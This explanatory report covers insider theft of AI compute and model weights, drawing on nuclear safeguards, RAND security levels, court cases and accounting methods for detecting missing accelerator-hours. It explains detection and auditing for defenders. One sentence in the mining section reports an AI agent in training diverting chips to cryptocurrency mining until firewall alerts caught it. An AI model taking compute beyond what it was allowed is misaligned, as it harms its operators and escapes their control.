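# Insider diversion of AI compute and model weights: how it is detected and audited

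## What insiders can take, and the two patterns of taking it

Employees of companies that build advanced AI models can take compute and model weights without breaking in. Compute, short for computing capacity, is time on the specialised chips (accelerators) that a company uses to train and run its models. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the files that store them and suitable hardware can run the model. Insider diversion happens when someone with authorised access uses the compute or copies the weights for a purpose the organisation has not authorised.

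Ordinary computer security is designed mostly to keep outsiders out, and does little about someone who already has a valid password. To catch an insider, an organisation has to compare records of how much compute it had and where it went, whether approved jobs did the work their owners declared, who opened the weights, what left the network, and how staff behaved. Employees of nuclear plants can carry material out, so the nuclear industry has a similar problem and has faced it for much longer. Much of the vocabulary for insider diversion comes from that industry.

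### Who counts as an insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes security guidance for nuclear plants and the states that regulate them. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider as a person with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit, or help with, an unauthorised act. The word "could" means that the definition covers everyone with access, whatever their intent.

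Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they have at least one of access, authority and knowledge. Access is permission to reach a place, machine or file, physically or remotely. Authority is the power to carry out operations or direct others to do so. Knowledge means knowing how the facility works, possibly including how its safeguards work. One of these can be enough. In the IAEA's example, a headquarters manager can hardly get into the plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order. The equivalent at an AI company would be a research director who never logs in to the computing cluster but can sign for the release of a thousand chips.

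The IAEA counts people at every level of an organization as insiders, along with contractors, vendors and visiting inspectors. For an AI company, it makes sense to add people who still have access after their job ends. Insiders' motives include money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion. Some insiders have no motive because an outsider is exploiting their account without their knowledge, and an access log may not distinguish them from deliberate thieves.

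An insider with valid credentials can still act without authorisation. For the theft of AI know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies "without authorization" to the acquisition or transfer itself, whatever access the person legitimately has. The same rule works for weights and compute.

### Weights, compute and the people who handle them

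Stealing weights is attractive mainly because training a model is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years, and reports training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves) and enough compute to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are for an older generation of models, but the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the holder of stolen weights can immediately run the model or train it further,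 without doing any research. The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy.

The size of model weights also helps the defender. Files for the largest models run to terabytes, so copying one takes time, storage and network capacity, all of which leave traces. Know-how is harder to track because an engineer can memorize an architectural idea and leave with it, and no audit of files or chips will detect the loss.

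Compute is worth taking because it is expensive and useful for almost anything. An insider might use it for a private model, a side business, work for an outside buyer, or runs of the company's own models that colleagues would not have approved. The last use deserves attention because an insider already has the weights and chips in the same place and does not need to move anything off the network. Compute is measured in accelerator-hours, each equal to one chip available or in use for one hour, so a thousand chip-years is about 8.8 million accelerator-hours.

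A threshold in accelerator-hours for what counts as a small taking needs regular revision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held, the number of accelerator-hours that a company had decided to ignore would do eight times as much work two years later.

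Many people handle these assets, because a model needs protecting in several settings and each has its own staff. RAND distinguished five: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself.

- Researchers start training jobs, adjust trained models and test them. They have good reasons to read weights and to use compute irregularly, which makes their normal behaviour hard to describe.
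- Cluster administrators allocate chips to jobs and maintain the machines. They may also control the usage records that would show a diversion.
- Engineers who look after inference servers, the machines that hold the weights and run the model to answer requests, work close to live copies.
- Security staff may hold encryption keys, manage permissions and read the logs, so they know what the company watches.
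- Contractors and vendors come in at odd points. RAND mentioned specialists who help to configure servers and firms that manage a client's cloud spending.

Most of these people need only the model's services, not the file. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model, the trained network with its architecture and weights, from the system built around it. RAND similarly observed that most uses of weights do not require flexible permission to read all of them. Some experts RAND interviewed held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. To ease this conflict, RAND suggested giving people narrow software interfaces that let them work with the weights but make copying difficult.

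### Abrupt, protracted and mixed taking

The IAEA asks plant operators to plan for two kinds of theft. Abrupt theft is the unauthorised removal of a target, or of a significant quantity of material, in a single act. Protracted theft is the "repeated unauthorized removal of potentially small quantities", from one place or from several. An insider steals slowly to keep the losses too small for the plant's measurements to detect, and can also falsify records to repeat the same small removal without being caught.

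Both definitions apply to compute and weights with little change. Abrupt diversion of compute would be one very large unauthorised job, such as one using several thousand chips over a weekend. Protracted diversion would be using a few chips every night for a year. For weights, abrupt diversion would be copying out a complete checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) in one transfer, and protracted diversion would be copying it out in pieces. At 20 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take 100 days.

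Every diverted accelerator-hour has some use on its own, so the loss grows steadily from the first night. Part of a checkpoint, however, is generally worth far less than its share of the whole, and parts of two different checkpoints do not combine into a working model. An insider who copies weights slowly therefore gives the defender a long period in which a single good alarm can still prevent most of the damage.

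"Abrupt" and "protracted" describe how much an insider takes in each act. Either kind of theft can be planned or unplanned. An insider may prepare a single act for months, and the IAEA expects insiders to choose both the weakest target and the best moment. Another insider may start taking a little at a time without any plan.

An insider can also combine the two patterns. A thief of nuclear material can accumulate it a little at a time in a hidden place inside the facility, then remove it later, possibly all at once. The IAEA also warns that enough material from a lightly guarded category can add up to the equivalent of a strictly guarded one. An insider can steal model weights in much the same way, by gathering pieces on an internal machine and then taking them out together. Chip time can't be stored, but an insider who diverts modest amounts of it for months may end up with a trained model,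 and can then take out its weights in one evening. An investigator who looks only at that evening will see the abrupt theft of a file the company didn't know it had.

### What is used up and what is copied

Nuclear accounting works because the material stays put. If a plant's records are in doubt, inspectors can close the store, weigh the material and compare the result with the expected amount. Neither compute nor weights can be checked this way, though for different reasons.

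When an insider diverts an accelerator-hour, the owner loses it, so accounts can reveal the loss as they can reveal missing material. Any available capacity not recorded as used, idle or out of service has to be explained. Unlike material, however, chip time cannot be stored, so an inspector cannot count it afterwards. If the log lists the chips as idle, the entry can be tested only against another measurement made at the time, such as electricity consumption. An audit therefore depends on records made while the hours were passing, and on who could alter them afterwards. If an insider books private work to an approved project, the totals still balance, and only a check on what the job actually did can expose the diversion.

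Copying model weights leaves the original file in place and the model working as before, so an inventory of checkpoints will find nothing missing. The copying can show up in records as other events: someone reading the file, data moving between machines, a new copy appearing somewhere, or a large amount of data leaving the protected network (egress). These traces exist only if the company was recording them, and monitoring egress alone will miss a copy that stays inside the network. If a company discovers a diverted compute job late, it can still stop the job and keep the remaining hours, but it cannot recall a copy of its weights.

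Three quantities describe how well any of these checks works. Detection probability is the chance that a check raises an alarm when someone has carried out a diversion of a given size and pattern. The false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing wrong has happened. The base rate is the share of people or events that are in fact malicious. Among mostly honest staff it is very low, so even a good detector may produce mainly false alarms. A more sensitive setting usually raises both the detection probability and the number of false alarms, and protracted diversion exploits the resulting reluctance to investigate small discrepancies.

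A company can detect a diversion without finding out who did it. The IAEA judges that an insider who works by stealth might accept some risk of detection but would probably not risk being identified, and would likely stop if identification became probable. From a gap in the compute accounts, a company can learn that hours are missing, but not who took them. A log that ties each access to one person's account is a stronger deterrent, provided that staff do not share accounts and cannot edit the log.

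### RAND's security levels

Discussions of how well AI companies protect their weights often use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of the attackers | Insiders |
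|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Left out |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Left out |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have much less money and skill but significant access | Included for the first time |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Included, with stronger measures |
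| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Included, with stronger measures |

A company can fully meet RAND's SL2 without having considered the threat from its own employees, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND's description of SL2 allows for several untracked copies of the weights, made by researchers who wanted them on another server, as long as the company either prevents copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can no longer simply make another copy.

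The insider at SL3 is someone using their own resources, such as a disgruntled employee. RAND counted bribery, extortion and the placing of trained candidates among the methods of outside attackers, so an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service is classed with that sponsor, at SL4 or SL5, even if the two insiders have the same job title and permissions. RAND's list does not add an advanced insider-threat programme or occasional integrity tests of employees until SL4.

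RAND's security levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them insider-threat specialists, and found broad agreement about SL1 and SL2, some dispute about the details of SL3 and much deeper disagreement about the higher levels. The levels also cover only model weights. RAND's overview of SL3 includes multi-person approval for sensitive access, automated anomaly detection and an insider-threat programme, but no accounting of chip time, so a company could meet it and still not notice somebody using its cluster without permission.

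RAND has since extended this work. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes, in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries among others, to see how an authority might make AI developers adopt common standards. They found four elements essential, including verification through audits and reporting. The 2024 levels contain no mechanism for verification, and RAND offered them as information for security teams and said they were not a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker, renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) and added a parallel series, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind the models. In this report, SL always means the levels for weights.

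The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at broadly SL3, but this is a commentator's estimate and doesn't show that they are well protected against insiders. RAND grouped insiders with cybercrime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap. A company that reached SL3 mainly by keeping criminals out might have done little about its own staff.

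## Recorded cases of insider diversion and how they came to light

Public records include cases of insiders diverting computing capacity, and one of an engineer whom a jury convicted of taking AI secrets from Google. As of late November 2026, no confirmed case of an insider copying the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) appears to be public. The evidence therefore comes from related kinds of theft: employees mining cryptocurrency on their employers' machines, people taking documents or recording meetings, and fraud in banks and other firms.

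### Compute diverted to mining

Most publicly known cases of compute diversion involve cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer performs long, repetitive calculations and earns new coins from the currency's network. Mining suits an insider with spare machines because it requires no customers or data.

An early case appears in the March 2014 semiannual report to Congress from the Office of Inspector General of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). A researcher had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities, using more than $150,000 worth of computer time to produce bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities noted that he had connected remotely and might have tried to conceal what he was doing. The inspector general learned of the mining from reports, and did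 not publish how long it had lasted or what the universities noticed first. The researcher lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him government-wide.

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an online payments firm in Minnesota, in February 2020. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he repeatedly got into the firm's account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers, and used it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to the US Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025), this cost the company over $45,000, and Armbrust sold the coins for over $7,000. He pleaded guilty to one count of computer fraud. Whatever credentials he used still worked ten months after he resigned, so replacing them when he left would probably have prevented the scheme.

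The US Department of Justice did not explain how anyone noticed the mining. It cost Digital River roughly $7,500 a month on average, and someone who compared the monthly bill with the firm's planned work could in principle have seen it early. Armbrust first appeared in court on 1 November 2024, according to the department's *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2024), more than three years after the mining stopped.

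In both cases the insider gained far less than the owner lost. The NSF researcher's bitcoins were worth about 5 to 7 percent of the computer time used to mine them, and Armbrust's Ethereum about 16 percent. Mining on general-purpose machines wastes most of their value. An insider who trained a private model on a company's AI chips would be using them for work they do well, and might get close to the full value of the computer time. An AI company's cluster is therefore probably more tempting than the mining cases suggest.

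At Sarov, a closed Russian city that houses the Federal Nuclear Center, scientists tried to mine Bitcoin on a supercomputer that was supposed to stay off the internet. Morris (2018), in *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin*, relayed the BBC's report that connecting the machine alerted the centre's security department. Russian officials arrested an unknown number of scientists. It was not made public how much computing they used or how long the attempt lasted, although Morris's account suggests that the security staff reacted quickly. Because the internet connection triggered the warning, a private calculation run offline would not have set it off.

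Dark Reading's *Rogue Employees Mine Cryptocurrency Using Company Hardware* describes several more cases, in which detection times and penalties varied widely. In 2011 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation found mining software on the servers of its sports website within 30 minutes. An employee with high-level access had installed it, and the broadcaster restricted his access and supervised him closely. New York City's education department caught one employee trying to mine in 2013 and another in 2014. The first got a warning and the second lost four days of leave, worth $611. A communications analyst at the US Federal Reserve installed mining software on a server and altered some of its security safeguards to reach it from home. He pleaded guilty and received a $5,000 fine and 12 months of probation.

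In 2014, the security company Darktrace noticed heavy cryptocurrency mining in a European bank's data centre. The bank's technicians followed the cables under the floor and found more than a dozen servers mining around the clock. One or more employees had taken the machines on delivery, before anybody entered them in the bank's asset register. An audit that started from the register would have shown nothing missing, because the servers had never been in it. To discover the theft, the bank would have had to compare the register with an independent record, such as suppliers' invoices or the building's electricity use. This account comes from Darktrace's director of technology, and the company sells this kind of monitoring, so some caution is in order.

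Most cases with a known cause of discovery came to light through network traffic or unfamiliar software. None of these accounts mentions anyone noticing a shortfall in machine hours. Mining software usually connects to an outside pool, where many miners combine their work, and a security researcher quoted in Dark Reading recommended looking for those connections. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent in training diverted chips to mining, which the Alibaba-affiliated team noticed through firewall alerts. These alarms might miss an employee who trains a private model inside the company's own cluster, because that doesn't require an outside pool.

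### Documents taken from Google

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, CBS News reported in *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. According to evidence at the trial, he copied more than 2,000 pages of documents to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software the chips use to communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

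The reported number of files varies with the stage of the case. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a later indictment that alleged more than 1,000 unique files. The dates also vary slightly, since the original indictment put the end of the uploads at 2 May 2023.

The theft combined both patterns. Ding moved the material out over about a year, then downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. Unlike the nuclear thief who hides stolen material inside the plant, Ding kept it in a personal account, so the company's best chances to stop him came during the uploads.

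Google found those uploads only after learning that Ding had presented himself as chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. By then, about a year and a half had passed since the first upload and at least six months since the last. Around the same time, Ding told his manager he was leaving and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI searched his home in early January 2024 and arrested him two months later.

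Google evidently still had records good enough to reconstruct what had happened in 2022, but had lacked a reason to look at them. This is an argument for keeping transfer logs for years, even when nobody has time to examine most of them, because an outside clue can turn up long after the event. If weights were stolen, though, a clue that late would help only with a prosecution.

Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office. A badge reader identifies only the card, so confirming who used it requires a second record, such as a camera image or login location.

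The case is weak evidence about whether Google would have noticed someone copying weights, because two thousand pages of text and diagrams take up far less space than a large model's checkpoint. An alarm for unusually large transfers might miss the documents but catch the checkpoint. It might also miss a checkpoint moved in small enough pieces, and that possibility is harder to dismiss because Ding's uploads went unnoticed for a year.

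On 20 August 2026, federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of Ding's conviction, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not establish that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The ruling removed the seven espionage counts and left the seven trade-secret counts. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported in October that the United States had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities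 with ties to him.

RAND's security levels put an insider acting alone at SL3 and one working for a state at SL4 or SL5, but the overturned counts show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Prosecutors had the files, documents from Ding's Chinese company and his application to a government-backed talent programme, and they still could not prove the state connection to the judge's satisfaction. A security team that sees only an unusual upload will know far less, so it has to choose its defences without knowing which kind of insider it faces.

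### The recorder at OpenAI

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still before the courts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge does not concern weights or compute, but the investigation has a more detailed public timeline than most.

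Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, described the allegations in the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the accused engineer nearby almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there. The company then installed a camera, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and identify who planted it.

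A routine check turned up the first recorder, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. As far as the published accounts show, file and network monitoring played no part in the discovery. A recorder with its own storage can collect conversations without connecting to the company's network.

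Some digital traces existed beforehand. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that, for about a month up to 16 September, the engineer had asked an AI productivity tool about meeting rooms and their calendars. These queries look suspicious in hindsight, but other employees ask about rooms every day, so an alarm on all such questions would have been useless.

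The estimated delay before discovery has grown as the case has developed. The FBI's complaint dated the installation to about 28 September, two days before the discovery. In a 23 November court filing, prosecutors alleged that they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. They also wrote that he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. If these allegations are right, the recording went on for several weeks before anyone found a device.

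The indictment of 27 October charges the engineer only with interception, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. In November prosecutors first told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, but about a week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. Judge Alex Tse, who released him on a $1 million bond, said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

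OpenAI's statement about weights was narrower than one report of it. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reported the company as saying that nobody had taken any weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI actually said in October that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed them, so it could still find evidence that he had. How reassuring the statement is depends on whether OpenAI's records would have shown such access if it had happened.

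### Studies of many cases

A handful of cases can't show what is typical. Researchers at CERT, the security division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, have collected cases of insider crime since 2001 to look for patterns. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues examined 48 cases and described two types of thief. The "entitled independent" takes material they helped create, often feels that it is rightfully theirs, and commonly takes it to a new job. The "ambitious leader" wants more than their own work, plans further ahead, and recruits colleagues who have access to other files.

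At an AI company, the first type might be a researcher who leaves with a checkpoint he spent a year training. He would have legitimate access to the file, and it would be normal for him to read it. The second type is a problem for controls that require two people to approve an action, because the leader may have recruited both.

In *Using Centralized Logging to Detect Data Exfiltration Near Insider Termination* (2011), Hanley and Montelibano drew on CERT's database of more than 600 insider crimes of all kinds. They reported that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They suggested searching a person's recent outgoing messages when that person leaves. This takes little work because few people leave in any month, and those who do are more likely to steal than staff as a whole.

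The same search would have failed in Ding's case. His uploads from Google's network had ended more than seven months before he left, and in his last weeks he was downloading files from a personal account. A search going back a year or more would have found the uploads, but it would also have returned much more innocent activity to review. CERT's wording, "at least some of it", is consistent with earlier theft, since someone who takes a last batch in the final month may have been taking others for years.

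Fraud offers better evidence on slow schemes because auditors can reconstruct the accounts. The 2012 *Insider Threat Study* of US financial firms, by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues at CERT, analysed 80 fraud cases, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. It found that criminals who worked "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. On average, the insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years before they began the fraud, and the victim took another 32 months to discover it. Most cases came to light through an audit, a customer's complaint or a colleague's suspicion.

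Background checks at hiring would have done little to stop someone who began five years later. The 32-month average is also longer than the useful life of many AI models, so if discovery took that long, stolen weights could lose most of their value before the theft was discovered.

The link between slowness and damage supports the claim that undetected small thefts add up, but it cannot establish that an insider does better by choosing to steal slowly. Any scheme that goes undetected for longer has more time to do damage, whatever its style, and an insider who planned to steal slowly but was caught in the second week would be recorded as a small, short case.

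The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, has a larger sample. Every two years it surveys fraud examiners about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024* covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, more than three times as many as any other method, including automated monitoring. Over half of the tips came from employees.

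The 12-month median and CERT's 32-month average are hard to compare directly, because a few very long frauds can pull an average up and the two samples cover different industries and years. Both are far longer than the 30 minutes the Australian broadcaster took to find the mining software.

Tips may work less well for AI assets. A fraud usually has a victim who eventually checks a balance, and a supplier or customer who can complain. Colleagues might notice diverted compute if their own jobs were waiting for chips, but diversion from a cluster with idle capacity would inconvenience nobody, and neither would copying weights. A tip about copied weights would have to come from someone who saw the preparations, or from an outsider who came across the stolen model or, as with Ding, the thief's new company.

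### Cases that nobody counts

These figures cover only thefts that somebody discovered, so they overrepresent thefts that are easy to discover.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of all diversions are conspicuous, with a 20 percent chance of discovery each month, and half are discreet, with a 2 percent chance. All of them start at the same time and continue until someone discovers them. After two years, investigators will have found 99.5 percent of the conspicuous diversions but only 38 percent of the discreet ones. Conspicuous diversions will then make up 72 percent of the discovered cases, although they are half of all diversions.

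The durations are even more misleading. A discreet diversion in this example would last 50 months on average before discovery, but those found within the first two years will have lasted only about 11 or 12 months on average, because the longest are still running. A reader of the case file would conclude that even discreet thieves are caught in about a year. In real data, the distortion depends on how long investigators have been looking and on how secretive the thieves are, which nobody knows. The median of 12 months and the average of 32 are therefore better read as delays among thieves who were caught.

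Even a discovered case may never reach a court or a research database, because the company may dismiss the employee quietly to avoid embarrassment or because it can't prove enough. Prosecutors also prefer cases with clear evidence and a large loss. If employers published their own counts, these would overstate diversion by including other conduct. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The three replied in a public letter that such abrupt firings could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. A policy breach like this is not evidence that anyone took compute or weights.

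Selection also distorts comparisons between detection methods. If few firms run automated monitoring, it will account for few discoveries, however well it works where it is used. It may also stop some schemes so early that no fraud examiner investigates them. The 43 percent for tips is therefore a share of discovered cases and does not directly measure the chance that a tip will expose any particular theft. The same problem applies to the missing compute cases, because an organisation that has never compared its available accelerator-hours with its recorded use cannot have caught anyone that way.

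Estimates of the frequency of insider diversion rest on guesswork. Darktrace's director of technology told Dark Reading that the number of its customers with mining software on their systems had risen from between five and ten a month to as many as 220 by the end of 2017. He blamed most of the rise on outside criminals and said he believed insiders accounted for about a quarter of the total. His figures covered only one security company's customers. Calculating a base rate requires a count of all the people or systems that investigators examined, including those not involved in diversion, and the published cases don't provide that count.

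The lack of recorded cases of insiders diverting weights has several possible explanations: insiders may not have tried, controls may have stopped them, companies may have kept successful thefts quiet, or copies may have left without anyone noticing. The public cases don't show which of these apply. A company can learn more about how well it detects diversion by having a trusted team carry out harmless test diversions of known size, then measuring how many its checks catch and how long they take.

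## Keeping accounts of computing capacity

To notice missing accelerator-hours, a company needs a ledger of how many it had in a given period and where they went. Operators of large clusters already collect most of these figures because idle chips are expensive. But records kept to save money need some changes before they can reveal theft.

### Building the ledger

The ledger starts with a count of chips. NVIDIA is the main maker of AI chips, and its *Field Identifiers* lists the measurements its data-centre chips can report, including a serial number and a unique identifier for each chip. Staff can compare the identifiers with the asset register, and with suppliers' invoices to catch thefts like the one at the European bank.

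A small error in a hardware count can represent many accelerator-hours. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) gives the size of a research cluster at Princeton University as 319 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator), but its hardware list of 20 machines with two GPUs each and 69 with four adds up to 316. This is probably a mistake, or a few machines differ from the rest, but over the ten-day study three GPUs amount to 720 accelerator-hours.

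The next figure is the number of accelerator-hours available, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, adjusted for any chips that arrived or left partway through. Calculating this separately is better than copying it from a report, which may leave hours out. *SIGMA* (2025) gives monthly totals for a training platform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The totals for May and July 2025 are both 1,543,680 accelerator-hours, exactly what the platform's maximum of 2,144 chips provides in 30 days, although both months have 31. June has 30 days, but its total fits 29. The reporting period may have left out a day each month, but a day of 2,144 chips is 51,456 accelerator-hours, and a ledger that began with the published total would not show them as missing.

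The hours charged to jobs come from the scheduler, the program that assigns waiting jobs to free chips. SchedMD's *sreport* documents the reporting command for Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The command counts ordinary processors by default, so staff have to request GPU hours explicitly. Its "allocated" figure also includes hours when reserved machines ran nothing. A ledger should list those hours separately.

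Operators use health checks and repair tickets to count the hours lost to faults and maintenance. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters that check every machine every five minutes and assign no new jobs to a machine that fails until it passes. Detecting a fault can take much longer. On the *SIGMA* platform, it took an average of 26.79 hours in March 2025 and 1.09 hours in July, after the operators had automated it. Until a fault is detected, the ledger may show the broken chips as idle or even as working.

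Idle hours need the most care because SchedMD defines them as the time that falls into none of the other categories. The categories in a Slurm report therefore always add up to the total. A report posted to a Slurm mailing list, *sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*, covers July 2023 to August 2024. Its categories of processor time add up to exactly 100 percent, although the cluster had records for only 99.86 percent of the period. Machines that joined or left partway through could explain the gap, but adding up the categories would not reveal it.

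To find unaccounted hours, a company has to measure idle time independently, using the chips' activity counters, and define what counts as idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) uses activity below 5 percent for 30 minutes. In *Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools*, NVIDIA uses an hour without any activity. The two definitions will give different idle hours for the same cluster, so changing the definition mid-year would create a discrepancy unrelated to theft.

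### The balance and its nuclear model

Whatever the records still can't explain is the unaccounted difference:

**Unaccounted difference = hours available − (hours charged + hours idle + hours out of service)**

Nuclear plants calculate a similar quantity, called material unaccounted for (MUF):

**Material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory**

The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* defines the book inventory as the last physical count plus or minus every recorded change since, and the physical inventory as the amount that staff measure, or derive from measurements, at the new count. In a compute ledger, the available hours correspond to the book inventory because they show how much there should be. The hours that staff can trace correspond to the physical inventory. Chip time can't be stored, so the ledger starts each day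 from zero.

The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero at a plant that only stores sealed items, and treats any other result as a serious problem. Some MUF is expected at a plant that processes material, because its measurements are inexact. Chips are like sealed items, so their count should match the records exactly. Accelerator-hours are more like processed material, so a small discrepancy is normal.

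Slurm calculates idle time as whatever remains after the other categories are subtracted. The IAEA does not allow this method for nuclear material. A plant may estimate how much material is stuck in its equipment, but it must base the estimate on earlier engineering studies, not on the gap in the current balance, because that gap would include any stolen material.

The unaccounted difference can also be negative, which usually means that some hours were counted twice. For example, if a job is still using a chip that an administrator has withdrawn from service, Slurm counts the chip as both allocated and down. Double counting in one part of a cluster can cancel out a real loss in another.

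### One day on 10,000 chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and closes its ledger every midnight. One day's entries might look like this:

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available (10,000 × 24) | 240,000 | 100% | Inventory and calendar |
| Charged to jobs | 216,000 | 90% | Scheduler |
| Idle | 12,000 | 5% | Chip counters |
| Out of service | 7,200 | 3% | Repair and maintenance tickets |
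| Unaccounted difference | 4,800 | 2% | No record |

This cluster is busy, but plausibly so. Meta's two clusters averaged 83 and 85 percent utilisation, and the *SIGMA* platform allocated 94.54 percent of its hours in July 2025. If the company had used Slurm's definition of idle time, its report would have shown 16,800 idle hours and no difference.

The 4,800 missing hours could come from 200 chips going unrecorded for the whole day, or the entire cluster for about 29 minutes. A gap that covers every machine at once suggests that the monitoring system went down. If the same 200 chips are missing from the records from midnight to midnight, that needs another explanation. If the same number of hours went missing every day, the total would reach 1.75 million accelerator-hours in a year.

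Testing is one innocent cause of missing hours. The *SIGMA* platform tests machines before assigning them to a job, and in July 2025 this took an average of 4.23 hours for a machine returning from a fault. The chips may be busy during the tests, but they aren't running any user's job. If 50 eight-chip machines each spent six hours in testing, auditors could use the test system's log to account for 2,400 of the missing chip-hours.

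The scheduler's database can also lose hours that a job really used. Slurm's administrators call a job a "runaway" if it has ended but the database still lists it as pending or running. In *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs*, Steve (2018) described a job that finished after 52 seconds but was later listed as a runaway, and asked why the repair left no time recorded for it. In *sacct issue* (2019), a thread about another user's problem, Chris Samuel pointed to an overloaded database that was discarding messages about parts of jobs. Losing the record of a three-hour job on 512 chips would account for another 1,536 missing chip-hours. The scheduler's separate log and the job's output files would show that the job had run.

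Suppose also that ten eight-chip machines failed and stopped reporting six hours before anyone marked them as out of service. The hardware error log would show when each fault began, which would explain 480 chip-hours.

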